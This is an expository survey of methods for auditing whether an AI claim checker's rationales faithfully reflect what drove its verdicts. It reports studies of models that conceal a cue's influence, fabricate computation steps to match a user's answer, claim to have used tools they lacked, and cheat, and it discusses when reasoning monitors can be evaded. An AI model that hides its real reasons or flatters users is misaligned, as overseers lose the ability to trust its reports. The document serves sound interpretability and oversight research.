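The auditor should save the evidence from one run and reuse it throughout the audit. In a system that searches the web, the speaker's name can end up in a query and bring back different documents, and a change of verdict could then be a proper response to new evidence.

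| What changes | Versions of the prompt | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | No name, the mayor, the opposition leader, an unknown resident | The name can change the meaning of a claim that contains "I" or "my" |
| Outlet | The same report under no name, a national newspaper, a party newsletter | An outlet's reliability can be a proper reason to discount evidence |
| User's belief | No opinion, "I think this is true", "I think this is false" | The model may respond to any assertion, whoever makes it |

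To test whether a speaker's name moved the verdict, an auditor should present every claim under every name, because otherwise the model would seem biased against a politician who simply makes more false claims. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) used this design with posts by three Spanish party leaders. Models playing voters judged each post once without an author and once under each leader's name. The effect of a name is the judgment with the name minus the judgment without it.

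*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a similar design for testing whether the named outlet affects the verdict. Its 192,000 judgments cover the same statements under true, generic and deliberately false source labels.

Tests of whether the user's belief moved the verdict need a comparison with other sources. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models also shift towards a claim when the prompt credits it to someone else. When a source that seemed reliable contradicted the user, the models sided with the source more often. An apparent tendency to please the user may therefore be a tendency to accept whatever is in the prompt. To distinguish the two, the auditor should keep the sentence and its position the same and change only the person it is credited to. The main prompts in *Authority Bias in Language Models*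 (2026) differed in wording and position as well as in source, so the study added a separate comparison that controlled for both.

The audit also needs cues that should not matter. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) gave each person who posted a claim a profile that included a star sign, a favourite colour and a pet. If a star sign moves verdicts as much as a job title does, the job title itself is probably not what is moving them.

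*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) offers auditors a method for finding influences that nobody has thought of. A language model reads 30 sample inputs and proposes factors that might sway a decision. For each factor, a model writes one version of every input that emphasises it and one that removes it. The team counts the decisions that flip in each direction. They keep a factor if one direction clearly predominates and the audited model cites the factor as a reason in no more than 30 percent of the flipped cases. To limit false alarms from testing many factors, they divide the usual significance threshold by the number of factors.

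The tests covered hiring, loan and university decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application identified the applicant as a member of a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debts as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by a good credit record in the other.

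Counting verdict changes in both directions is also useful when testing speakers, because a name does not always push verdicts toward the same label. Suppose that changing the speaker from the mayor to an unknown resident moves 60 of 1,000 verdicts from "refuted" to "supported" and 20 the other way. Random changes should split about evenly, so the surplus of 40 is a sign that the speaker affected the verdicts. If the split were 40 and 40, the changes could all be random.

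### Working out the admission rate

Take 1,000 claims that a checker does not label "supported". The auditor adds "I'm fairly sure this is true", and 130 verdicts move to "supported". In 39 of those cases, the rationale admits that the user's opinion played a part. The raw admission rate is

39 / 130 = 30 percent.

The auditor also runs the plain prompt a second time, and 30 verdicts move to "supported" without any cue. So roughly 30 of the 130 would probably have moved anyway, which leaves about 100 that the cue caused. In the 30 chance cases there was no influence to admit, but the raw rate counts silence about it as a failure. If all 39 admissions belong to the 100 real cases, the rate is

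39 / 100 = 39 percent.

This is an upper limit, because nobody can tell which of the 130 cases were due to chance. If a share a of the 30 chance cases also contains an admission, the rate among the real ones is

(39 − 30a) / 100.

If none of the chance cases contain an admission, a is 0 and the rate is 39 percent. If they contain admissions as often as the rest, a is 0.3 and the rate is 30 percent again. The true rate is probably between the two, unless admissions are more common when the cue had no effect. Under any of these assumptions, at least 61 of the 100 real cases contain no admission.

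The choice of control affects the result. Suppose an irrelevant sentence in the same position moves 50 verdicts, because any extra text can slightly change the model's output. Then the cue's content accounts for only about 80 of the 130, and the upper limit rises to 39/80, or 49 percent. Sampling error is also considerable, at about 8 points either way for a raw rate of 30 percent in 130 cases. Young ran each plain prompt only once, so that study has no count of chance moves to subtract, and its rates may be somewhat too low.

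The grader needs a rule for what counts as an admission. A rationale that begins "The user believes the claim is true" and then discusses only the accounts is not an admission, because it just repeats the prompt. A rationale that calls the user's opinion irrelevant is harder to classify. *Biases in the Blind Spot* counts such a dismissal as a mention, because a reader would at least learn that the factor was present. For a claim checker, recording it separately seems better, because the dismissal contradicts the comparison, which suggests that the opinion did influence the verdict.

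An audit should report both how many verdicts a cue changed and how often the written reasoning mentioned its influence. A checker may do less harm if a cue changes 10 verdicts in 1,000 and the reasoning never mentions it than if a cue changes 300 and the reasoning mentions it half the time.

### What tests on fact-checking have measured

Few studies have tested fact-checking models in this way, and the main ones recorded verdicts without examining rationales. There seems to be no published figure for how often a claim checker's rationale mentions the factor that changed its verdict.

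*Unequal Verdicts* (Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2026) presented 8,243 statements rated by PolitiFact with the speaker's job title in a neutral, a male and a female form, such as "Assembly Member", "Assemblyman" and "Assemblywoman". Six models answered only "true" or "false". Depending on the model, 9.8 to 35.1 percent of statements got different verdicts across the three forms.

Most of those changes may have little to do with gender. Llama 3.2 3B, the least stable model, changed about 23 percent of its verdicts between any two of the forms, as would be expected if its verdicts often varied at random. Error rates for the male and female forms differed by at most 2.8 percentage points in any model. The flip rates include changes that would happen on rerunning the same prompt, so they can't be used to estimate how many verdicts changed because of gender.

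AlDahoul and Zaki found even smaller effects for jobs. In October 2026 they gave seven commercial models 800 PolitiFact claims, attributed them all to the same invented person, and varied that person's job, using jobs such as line cook and vice-president of a logistics company. None of the models judged claims more harshly when the job was lower-status. Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly more lenient in those cases, by 0.62 points on a 100-point scale. Some open models became harsher on lower-status posters after one kind of training, but by less than one percentage point.

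A poster's record mattered more, as all seven commercial models were more doubtful when the profile mentioned two earlier posts that fact-checkers had rated false. In the six that gave ratings out of 100, doubt rose by 1.3 to 7.0 points. A person might reasonably use that information too when there is little evidence. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) found that GPT-4 and Gemini were slightly more accurate at spotting false political statements when the prompt named the speaker. Hiding the speaker may therefore make a checker that works from memory slightly less accurate, but it should not reduce the accuracy of a checker with good evidence.

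Blunter cues have larger effects. When Serafeimidi told models outright that a claim was false, they often judged it false. A builder who wants to measure an admission rate would do better to start with cues this strong, because a weak cue leaves too few cases to grade. If a job title changes 1 percent of verdicts and plain reruns change 3 percent, a test on 1,000 claims yields about 40 changed verdicts, only 10 of which changed because of the job title.

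## Looking inside the model for the source of the verdict

Text-based tests change the prompt or the rationale and compare the resulting verdicts, so they give only indirect evidence of how the model reached them. Whether a rationale is faithful depends on how the model reached its verdict on that particular run. With an open-weight model, an auditor can record the internal computation during the run. The recording consists of numbers, however, and any interpretation of them needs its own tests.

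### Reading a leaning before the rationale

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers per token. A probe makes its predictions from these numbers.

The probe that Cox and colleagues used to find early leanings is among the simplest. They averaged the activations x from just before the reasoning, separately for cases that ended in "yes" and in "no", and subtracted:

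w = μ_yes − μ_no.

The probe scores a new case by the cosine of the angle between x and w, and a higher score predicts "yes". The probe was judged by a ranking measure usually called AUC.

Two of the four tasks resemble checking a claim from memory. The model had to judge whether a statement contained an anachronism, or whether a sentence about sport was plausible. The probe predicted the model's answers with an AUC of at least 0.988 for anachronisms and between 0.808 and 0.961 for sport. It seems to detect which answer the model leans towards, even when that answer is wrong. Gemma 2 2B got only 77 percent of the anachronism questions right after reasoning, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.997. A probe that tracked only the truth would also predict many of the answers, because the model is usually right, but it would probably have scored nearer to 0.8.

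Boppana and colleagues found that simple probes did little better than chance at arbitrary points in the reasoning of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, but a probe that could combine activations from all the tokens so far worked well. On 215 of 522 mostly recall-based questions, this probe gave R1's final answer a probability of at least 90 percent throughout the reasoning. In one of these cases, R1 wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. On a question about Python, however, the probe's prediction switched at about the point where a difference between two versions of the language came up in the text.

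Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking were less than half as common in responses where the probe was confident throughout. So a rationale that changes course is some evidence that the model was really undecided, although changes in the text did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's output.

### Pushing the leaning the other way

A probe's success does not show that the model uses what the probe reads. To test this, Cox and colleagues steered the model, which means changing its activations while it writes. At every token after the prompt, they replaced x with

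x + αw,

where a positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". For comparison, they applied an equally large push in a random direction at right angles to w. Pushing along w flipped more answers, and the difference was clearest in the larger models.

The steered models often wrote rationales that supported their changed answers. In one case, a model that had correctly called a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi implausible wrote, once steered, that Messi was a basketball player and accepted the sentence. In other cases, the model stated true premises and then gave an answer that did not follow from them, which suggests that steering changed the answer without acting through the written reasoning. But steering also acted on the tokens of the answer itself, so some answers may have changed only because it made one final word more likely than another.

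Steering had little effect on the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tested. It worked better in *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), which studied reasoning models that were deciding whether to call an outside tool. Steering flipped 7 to 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision.

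Model size may affect such results. Chen, Plaat and van Stein took two models that are tiny by current standards and copied internal features from runs with written reasoning into runs without it. This made the right answer to mathematics problems more likely in the model with 2.8 billion parameters, but had no reliable effect in the one with 70 million.

### Detecting a cue the rationale leaves out

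The most useful probe for auditing a claim checker would be one that detects when a cue has changed the verdict. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, trained a probe of this kind on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions. They compared each model's answers with and without a hint, such as an expert's suggestion, and removed cases whose reasoning mentioned the hint. When a model gave the hinted answer, the probe was used to predict whether the model had switched to that answer or would have chosen it anyway.

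At the end of the reasoning, the probe did this better than GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that read the full text. The advantage was large for Qwen and Gemma and smaller for Llama. Before any reasoning, the probe did about as well as GPT-5 nano with the full text. When it also had to separate switches from cases where the model would resist the hint, its AUC was between 0.65 and 0.82.

A probe of this kind could flag suspicious verdicts without running the model twice on every claim, but it may not detect rationalization itself. When the model gives the hinted answer, the hint conflicts with the model's own leaning only if the model switched to that answer. The probe could succeed by detecting this conflict, without any information about how the model composed its rationale.

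The same study shows that a cue can be present in a model's activations without determining its answer. At the end of the reasoning, a probe could identify the answer the hint had favoured more than 86 percent of the time for Qwen and Gemma, and it remained accurate when the model had not followed the hint. If a probe can recover the mayor's name from a claim checker's activations, this shows that the model has processed the name, but not that the name affected the verdict.

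Models can also fail to use information that would have helped them. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right value in 73.9 percent of cases where a model gave the wrong one. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a probe judged with 89.8 percent accuracy whether a candidate answer was valid given some premises, while the model's own answers to the same questions were right only half the time.

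That study also tested the probe with the premises removed. Its AUC fell only from 0.962 to 0.817, so much of its success came from how plausible the candidate looked on its own. Claim checking needs the same control. For the bus-budget claim, an auditor could remove the accounts from the prompt and run the probe again. If the probe still predicts "refuted", it may be responding to how the claim sounds rather than to a comparison of the two cuts.

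### Tracing a calculation backward

A probe tests for something the researcher has already thought of, whereas an attribution graph starts from the output and maps which internal features contributed to it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

Single neurons in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, so the team trained a replacement for part of the model, with 30 million features that more often stand for one concept each. For a given prompt, software calculates how strongly the active features influence one another and the next token, then removes the weak connections. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce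 "Austin". When the team replaced the Texas features with California ones in the original model, it answered "Sacramento".

They then compared three written calculations.

| Task | What the model wrote | What the graph showed |
|---|---|---|
| Find the square root of 0.64 | The correct steps | The model computed the square root of 64 |
| Find the cosine of 23,423 | That it had used a calculator, which it did not have | No sign of a calculation, so probably a guess |
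| Find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, when the user reports getting 4 | That the cosine was 0.8 | The model divided the user's 4 by 5 |

In the last case, the text presents 0.8 as the computed cosine, but the model produced that number because it leads to the user's suggested answer. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5 moved the output away from 0.8. When the team changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to reach the new one. On the square root problem, the model reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

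Varying the user's suggestion requires no access to the model's internals, so an auditor can try it on any checker. For the bus-budget claim, the user could say in one prompt that they worked out the claim is true, and in another that they worked out it is false. If the model's rationale gives the 2011 cut as 25 percent in one case and 15 percent in the other, the model is probably working backward from the user's verdict.

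The graphs are incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. The method takes as given which earlier tokens the model attends to, so it cannot explain why the model used the suggested answer. A path missing from the graph is only weak evidence that the model skipped that computation, and the team accepts that the apparent guess at the cosine may have involved computation the graph did not capture. They also had a clear idea of what they might find, which an auditor checking an ordinary rationale often would not have.

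### Wrong steps and unfaithful steps

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, automated the reading of such graphs to detect incorrect steps rather than unfaithful ones. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification, builds a graph for each step that Llama 3.1 8B writes and reduces it to statistics, such as how many features are active and how densely they connect. From these statistics, a classifier predicts whether the step is correct.

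The classifier's AUC was 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on school mathematics problems, compared with 0.76 and 0.63 for the best competing method on each. To catch 95 percent of the wrong steps in the school problems, it would also have to flag about 80 percent of the correct ones. When trained on the school problems and tested on arithmetic, it scored 0.55, barely better than guessing. Zhao and colleagues consider the method too computationally intensive for routine use.

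One of their examples shows how a wrong step can be faithful. To evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9, then multiplied 7 by 14 too early and ended at 105. The graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the team set that feature to zero, the model added 14 and 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. The original text was wrong, but it seems to match what the model did. Conversely, a correct comparison of the two bus-budget cuts would count as a correct step even if the speaker's name had determined the verdict.

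In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) blur the distinction between a signal that predicts errors and a doubt that the model is hiding. Their probe predicted whether a small Qwen model's solution to a mathematics problem was wrong with an AUC of 0.95, yet the model's stated confidence was nearly as high for wrong solutions (4.55 out of 5) as for right ones (4.87). They call a solution unfaithful if the stated confidence and the probe's error score are both high. But the error score may partly reflect how hard the problem is, which would help explain why the probe was poor at choosing among attempts at the same problem. With 12 attempts per problem, the probe's choice was correct 62 percent of the time, while a majority vote was correct 75 percent of the time.

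Attempts to correct the reasoning through this signal also failed. Steering against it raised accuracy by at most 4 points. Blending in activations from a correct solution lowered accuracy to zero in one test, but we can learn little about what the signal normally does from an intervention that ruins the output.

### A detector trained on unfaithful rationales

VERITAS, which Wang, He and colleagues (2026) present in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, targets unfaithfulness directly. It first translates activations into words. If h is the activation at some layer, the translation is

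softmax(U · norm(J h)).

Here J is the average effect of that layer on the model's last layer, and U is the matrix that normally turns the last layer into scores for each possible token. "Norm" rescales the result, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. The output is a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to write.

The method then divides each rationale into five equal parts. For questions with both a faithful and an unfaithful rationale, it computes the average difference in activations between the two for each layer and part, and finds the words closest to that difference. On one dataset these included "text", "provided" and "assess". For a new rationale, VERITAS measures where these words are active, which are strongest and how their strength changes. A simple classifier uses these measurements to assign a label.

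Wang and colleagues compared it with seven baselines. Two were probes on activations, and the others included a language-model judge, the test that cuts the reasoning short, and the confidence tracking of Lewis-Lim and colleagues. The table gives balanced accuracy with activations from Qwen3-4B. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure.

| Dataset | Rationales | Labelled unfaithful | Best baseline | VERITAS |
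|---|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide (questions with misleading hints) | 1,016 | 88% | 0.819 | 0.852 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 354 | 23% | 0.730 | 0.765 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 400 | 32% | 0.709 | 0.719 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 389 | 28% | 0.726 | 0.768 |
| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 161 | 40% | 0.552 | 0.641 |

VERITAS averaged 0.749, compared with 0.655 for the best single baseline. With Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 0.737 and 0.644. The paper's headline gain of 16.0 percent over probes is relative and amounts to about 10 points.

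Part of this lead may come from the set-up. VERITAS was trained with equal weight on both classes and the probes were not, which puts the probes at a disadvantage in balanced accuracy when one class is much larger. AUC is less sensitive to this difference, and with Llama, VERITAS beat the best baseline on each dataset by only 0.002 to 0.022 in AUC, although no single baseline was best on all five datasets. The judges were also weak, with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no reasoning of their own.

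A more basic problem is that, in most cases, VERITAS uses activations from a model that did not write the rationale. Ten models wrote the BonaFide rationales and four wrote the rest, but Wang and colleagues fed the rationales to Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B and recorded their activations. When the models differ, the detector may pick up useful signs of unfaithfulness in the text, but it cannot observe the computation that produced the answer.

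The labels also have limits. BonaFide counts a rationale that follows a hint as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint, which a reader could check without looking at the model's activations. In the other four datasets, experts labelled the rationales by reading them. The experts largely agreed with each other, but Jacovi and Goldberg's objection still applies, since people cannot tell from a text what produced the answer.

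An auditor of a claim checker would do better to record the checker's own activations and label the cases by intervention. A case would count as unfaithful if removing the speaker's name reliably changed the verdict and the rationale did not mention the name's influence. The auditor should also test the detector on kinds of cue that were absent from its training, such as the user's opinion or the name of a news outlet, because it may have learned only to recognise prompts that contain a politician's name.

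## What a test result does and does not establish

Different tests of faithfulness can give opposite results for the same rationale. When the model switched its bus-budget verdict to "supported" after a user wrote "I'm fairly sure this is true", its rationale didn't mention the user's comment, so the rationale fails the hint test. But if an auditor replaces that rationale with dots and the verdict goes back to "refuted", the same rationale passes the filler test, because the verdict depended on its text.

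### Omission or false account

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez, Wu and colleagues argue that people often mistake rationales for explanations. They estimated that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret a model. In a November 2026 revision, they used GPT-4o to classify excerpts and estimated that the central claims of 21.7 percent of papers depend on treating it this way.

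They want causal validation, which is evidence that changing a written step, or the internal activity behind it, changes the answer. But they don't think this is enough to make a rationale faithful, because it may still leave out other influences on the answer. The bus-budget rationale above meets their causal standard but doesn't mention the user's influence.

The revised paper sets four conditions for faithfulness: each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, the text must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. The last condition is awkward because a rationale that accurately records a miscalculation would fail it. The paper also calls the four conditions jointly necessary but describes soundness as "not a strict requirement".

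Zaman and Srivastava object to treating every omission as unfaithfulness, because a model's computation is spread over many parts working at once and a short text has to compress it. Barez and colleagues now accept that a rationale need not state every computation, so the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. They still disagree about how much it proves when a rationale leaves out a hint. In a hint test, the hint has by design changed the answer, so it is hard to dismiss as a minor detail.

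Barez and colleagues call a rationale that hides the influence of a biased prompt "actively misleading", but describe one that leaves out a mental shortcut as "lossy, not false". Their example of a shortcut is Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined a rough lookup of "something near 36 plus something near 60" with other addition features. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. "Lossy" seems too mild for that explanation, since the model apparently described a method it had not used.

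### What the other tests add

Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result. They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on easy science and commonsense questions, adding one of three hints to each question: a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in metadata tags, or black squares marking an option. In about 80 percent or more of the cases where the hint changed the answer, the rationale did not mention the hint's influence. With the tags and squares, nearly every rationale left it out.

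They then ran the filler and unlearning tests on the rationales that had failed. Between 0 and 61 percent passed the filler test, depending on the model, questions and hint. For Llama 3.2 3B, between 57 and 97 percent of the rationales they could test passed the unlearning test.

The unlearning figures depend on some lenient choices. A rationale passed if making the model forget any one step changed its answer, so longer rationales had more chances to pass. The test also applies only when the rationale isn't empty and the model gives the same answer with and without it. For Llama 3 8B with the professor's hint, only 28 of 318 cases on one question set qualified, largely because many rationales were empty or degenerate.

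The pass rate also depends on the strength of the unlearning. In a trial with Gemma 3 4B, doubling the learning rate raised the pass rate from 27 to 80 percent but lowered the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same from 96.5 to 88.6 percent. The team used the lower learning rate in that case because they required at least 95 percent of unrelated answers to stay the same.

These tests measure whether the written steps, or the knowledge behind them, affect the answer. Even a perfect score would not show that a rationale mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a failed hint test does not make the whole text irrelevant, but an auditor who wants to know whether the text left out the user's opinion still needs the hint test.

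### One admission in sixteen

If models leave out hints because a short text can't include everything, repeated attempts should sometimes mention them. Zaman and Srivastava therefore generated 128 rationales per question. Suppose n of them lead to the hinted answer and c of those admit the hint. The chance that k rationales drawn from the n include at least one admission is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

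where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor's hint and k = 16, this averaged close to 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 0.5 for the two small Llama models. With the metadata tags or black squares, more attempts barely helped. A larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, improved with all three hints.

Zaman and Srivastava take this rise as evidence that the rationales are incomplete rather than only occasionally honest. But the formula never gives a lower value for a larger k, so any model that sometimes reports using a hint will show a rise.

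Their own figures suggest that occasional honesty would produce different curves for different hints, although they also argue that the curves would be similar. On one question set, Gemma's single rationales admitted the professor's hint in 17 percent of the cases it had changed, and the metadata hint in 0.4 percent. If each new rationale independently had the same chance of admitting the hint, 16 attempts would produce at least one admission 95 percent of the time for the professor's hint and 7 percent for the metadata hint, which is roughly the pattern they found.

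An acknowledgment of the hint in one draft does not help a reader who sees only another. If every rationale were equally likely to acknowledge the hint, a value of 0.9 at k = 16 would mean a chance of about 13 percent for each, so about 87 of every 100 readers would see a rationale that did not acknowledge it. Sampling is more useful to an auditor, who can read all 16 rationales and follow up a single acknowledgment by removing the hint.

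The 0.9 may also be too high, because the language model used to detect admissions was unreliable. Against 100 cases labelled by hand, its precision was 36 percent and its recall 31 percent. With the published accuracy of 80 percent, these rates imply that it flagged 14 cases, of which 5 contained real admissions, and missed 11 others. It therefore wrongly flagged 9 of the 84 cases without an admission. At that rate, if the errors were independent, a set of 16 rationales with no admissions would have about an 84 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

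The judge reported almost no admissions with the metadata hint, so false alarms must have been much rarer there. The team repeated the filler and unlearning tests on rationales that contained no words from the hint, and the results held. They did not repeat the sampling experiment this way.

### Influence that passes through the rationale

Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of a change into a part that passes through an intermediate step and a part that goes around it. Here the change is the hint and the intermediate step is the rationale. Let x be the prompt without the hint and x_h the prompt with it, and let c and c_h be the rationales the model writes for each. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over questions,

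direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

To measure the direct effect, the researcher adds the hint but keeps the rationale the model wrote without it. The indirect effect is measured by leaving the hint out and inserting the rationale the model wrote when it saw the hint. In an invented example about a bus budget, the hint is the user's opinion and p is the probability of the verdict "supported".

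| Prompt | Rationale | p |
|---|---|---|
| Without the opinion | Written without it | 0.10 |
| With the opinion | Written without it | 0.25 |
| Without the opinion | Written with it | 0.60 |
| With the opinion | Written with it | 0.85 |

The direct effect is 0.15 and the indirect effect is 0.50. They do not add up to the total change of 0.75, because in this example the opinion and the altered rationale reinforce each other.

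Zaman and Srivastava studied rationales that never named the hint, and measured the hint's effect on the answer through the rationale (the indirect effect) and apart from it (the direct effect). With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect with the metadata tags, and generally smaller with the black squares. For Qwen3-32B with the metadata tags, the indirect effect was negative, so the rationale made the hinted answer less likely.

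These results count against the idea that the model decides first and the text has no effect on its verdict. But they may overstate how much the reasoning itself matters. The rationales printed in the paper end by naming an answer, and if those endings stayed in during the swap, the model could have copied them. Devasier masked such words in his test of LLaDA for this reason.

A strong indirect effect can also occur when the written reasoning misleads the reader. One question asked what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, the model explained that the path must be complete and correctly answered "closed". When the metadata tags pointed to "open", it wrote that the path must be "unobstructed" and chose "open". If the hint affected the answer through that sentence, the rationale helped cause the answer, but its argument was wrong and it did not mention the hint.

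*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) bases its definition on the same idea, that influence should pass through the reasoning and not around it. The rationale about the "open" path could score well under that definition. An auditor of a claim checker would need to know both how much of a cue's influence passes through the text and whether the text mentions the cue.

### Three graders and the same rationales

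Even the simple question of whether a rationale admits a hint has no agreed answer. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three graders to the 10,276 changed answers from *Lie to Me*. A keyword search found admissions in 74.4 percent. Adding a panel of three language models for the cases without a keyword raised this to 82.6 percent, while a separate Claude judge found 69.7 percent, or 12.9 points fewer. (The keyword search's published rates for the separate cues average about 82 percent, so its overall figure is doubtful.)

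Young compared the combined grader with the Claude judge using Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each answered "yes" at random at its same overall rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

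| Cue | Keywords and panel | Claude judge | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Model's earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Answer key in tags | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Automatic grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
| Leaked answer | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |

For the professor's opinion, the two agreed on 56.5 percent of cases, and chance alone would give 53.7 percent agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06.

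The graders' disagreement was almost entirely in one direction, not random. The Claude judge rejected 883 admissions that the other grader had accepted, and the reverse happened only twice. The graders were applying a strict and a loose version of much the same rule. Because their "yes" rates were as far apart as 97.3 and 53.9 percent, kappa could not have been above about 0.06. When the answer key was in tags, they disagreed often in both directions, which is a more worrying kind of unreliability.

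In a typical disagreement between the keyword search and the Claude judge, the rationale mentions the professor's choice of B and then says that careful analysis also leads to B. The search counts this as an admission that the hint influenced the answer, and the judge does not. The judge's stricter reading seems better for auditing, because the model had chosen a different answer before it saw the hint.

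The choice of grader also changes which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 with the combined grader and seventh with the Claude judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8 percent with the combined grader and 74.8 percent with the Claude judge. Young had no human labels, so we can't tell from the study which grader was more accurate. An auditor should publish the grading rule, run a loose and a strict grader on the same rationales, and have people label a sample.

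### Labels for single rationales

These rates describe groups of cases, but a user usually wants to know about one. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to label individual rationales. They collected more than 1,000 rationales from four models, on logic, algebra, common misconceptions and biomedicine. Two experts marked each one as faithful or not, discussed their disagreements, and discarded the cases they could not resolve. Kappa, a measure of agreement, was between 0.81 and 0.97 afterwards, but discussing and discarding cases would raise it even if both experts were wrong about the model.

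The experts could not observe what had produced the answers, so they looked for visible signs. The most common were skipped steps (24 percent) and one-sided explanation (20 percent). A skipped step may mean that the model reached its answer another way, or it may mean only that the model left the step out for brevity.

Shen and colleagues tested eleven automatic detectors against these labels, and language models that judged the text usually did best. That may be partly because the models had the same kind of evidence as the experts.

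Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, found that whether a rationale was labelled unfaithful was closely tied to whether the answer was right. In the released data, 69 percent of the rationales labelled unfaithful led to wrong answers. Predicting "unfaithful" for every wrong answer gave an AUC of 0.70, as good as or better than any of the specialised measures they tested. A GPT-4o-mini judge had a higher overall AUC of 0.78, but its AUC was 0.83 among right answers and only 0.68 among wrong ones, which included most of the unfaithful cases.

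One measure scores a rationale as more faithful when removing its steps changes the probability of the answer more. Its AUC was 0.35, well below chance, which means it tended to score rationales labelled unfaithful higher than those labelled faithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that solved the problem can work out the answer again when a step is removed, while an answer that depends on a rationalization may change. The same reversal appeared in cases they had labelled by adding and removing hints, so the experts' labels are probably not the only cause.

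The filler test could mislead an auditor in the same way. If a verdict on the bus-budget claim changes when the rationale is removed, the verdict may have depended on a weak justification.

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes existing measures of faithfulness as proxies, because there is no ground truth for a model's underlying reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that these measures capture different aspects of faithfulness and that researchers should report several together. For a claim checker, that would mean publishing both the hint-test and filler-test results rather than averaging them into one score.

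### A weaker standard that may be enough

An observer can learn a lot from an incomplete rationale. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why a model's reasoning may reveal what it is doing. Models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, and on hard enough tasks they have to.

The second reason is how information moves through a transformer, the usual design for language models. For each token, information moves up through the layers, and in the standard design only a written token can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one. If a calculation has too many consecutive steps for one pass through the layers, the model must therefore write some of the results in the text. Korbak and colleagues add that people may not be able to understand those results, and that the text may not include everything relevant.

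Experiments broadly support the view that a rationale can be unfaithful in its details and still be informative about the behaviour an overseer cares about. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and caught many cases of cheating.

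*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) repeated a test of this kind on eleven models. The models rarely used a complex hint without mentioning it, with one clear exception, Qwen3.5-122B. All eleven sometimes used simple hints without mentioning them, though how often they did so varied about tenfold across models.

The cues that matter most in claim checking are simple. A model can distrust a politician or agree with a user without a long calculation, so this argument gives little reason to expect either influence to appear in the written reasoning. It would apply better to a checker that pieced together the expected verdict from scattered clues in a long search history. As models get better at silent reasoning, they will need to write down fewer of the cues they use.

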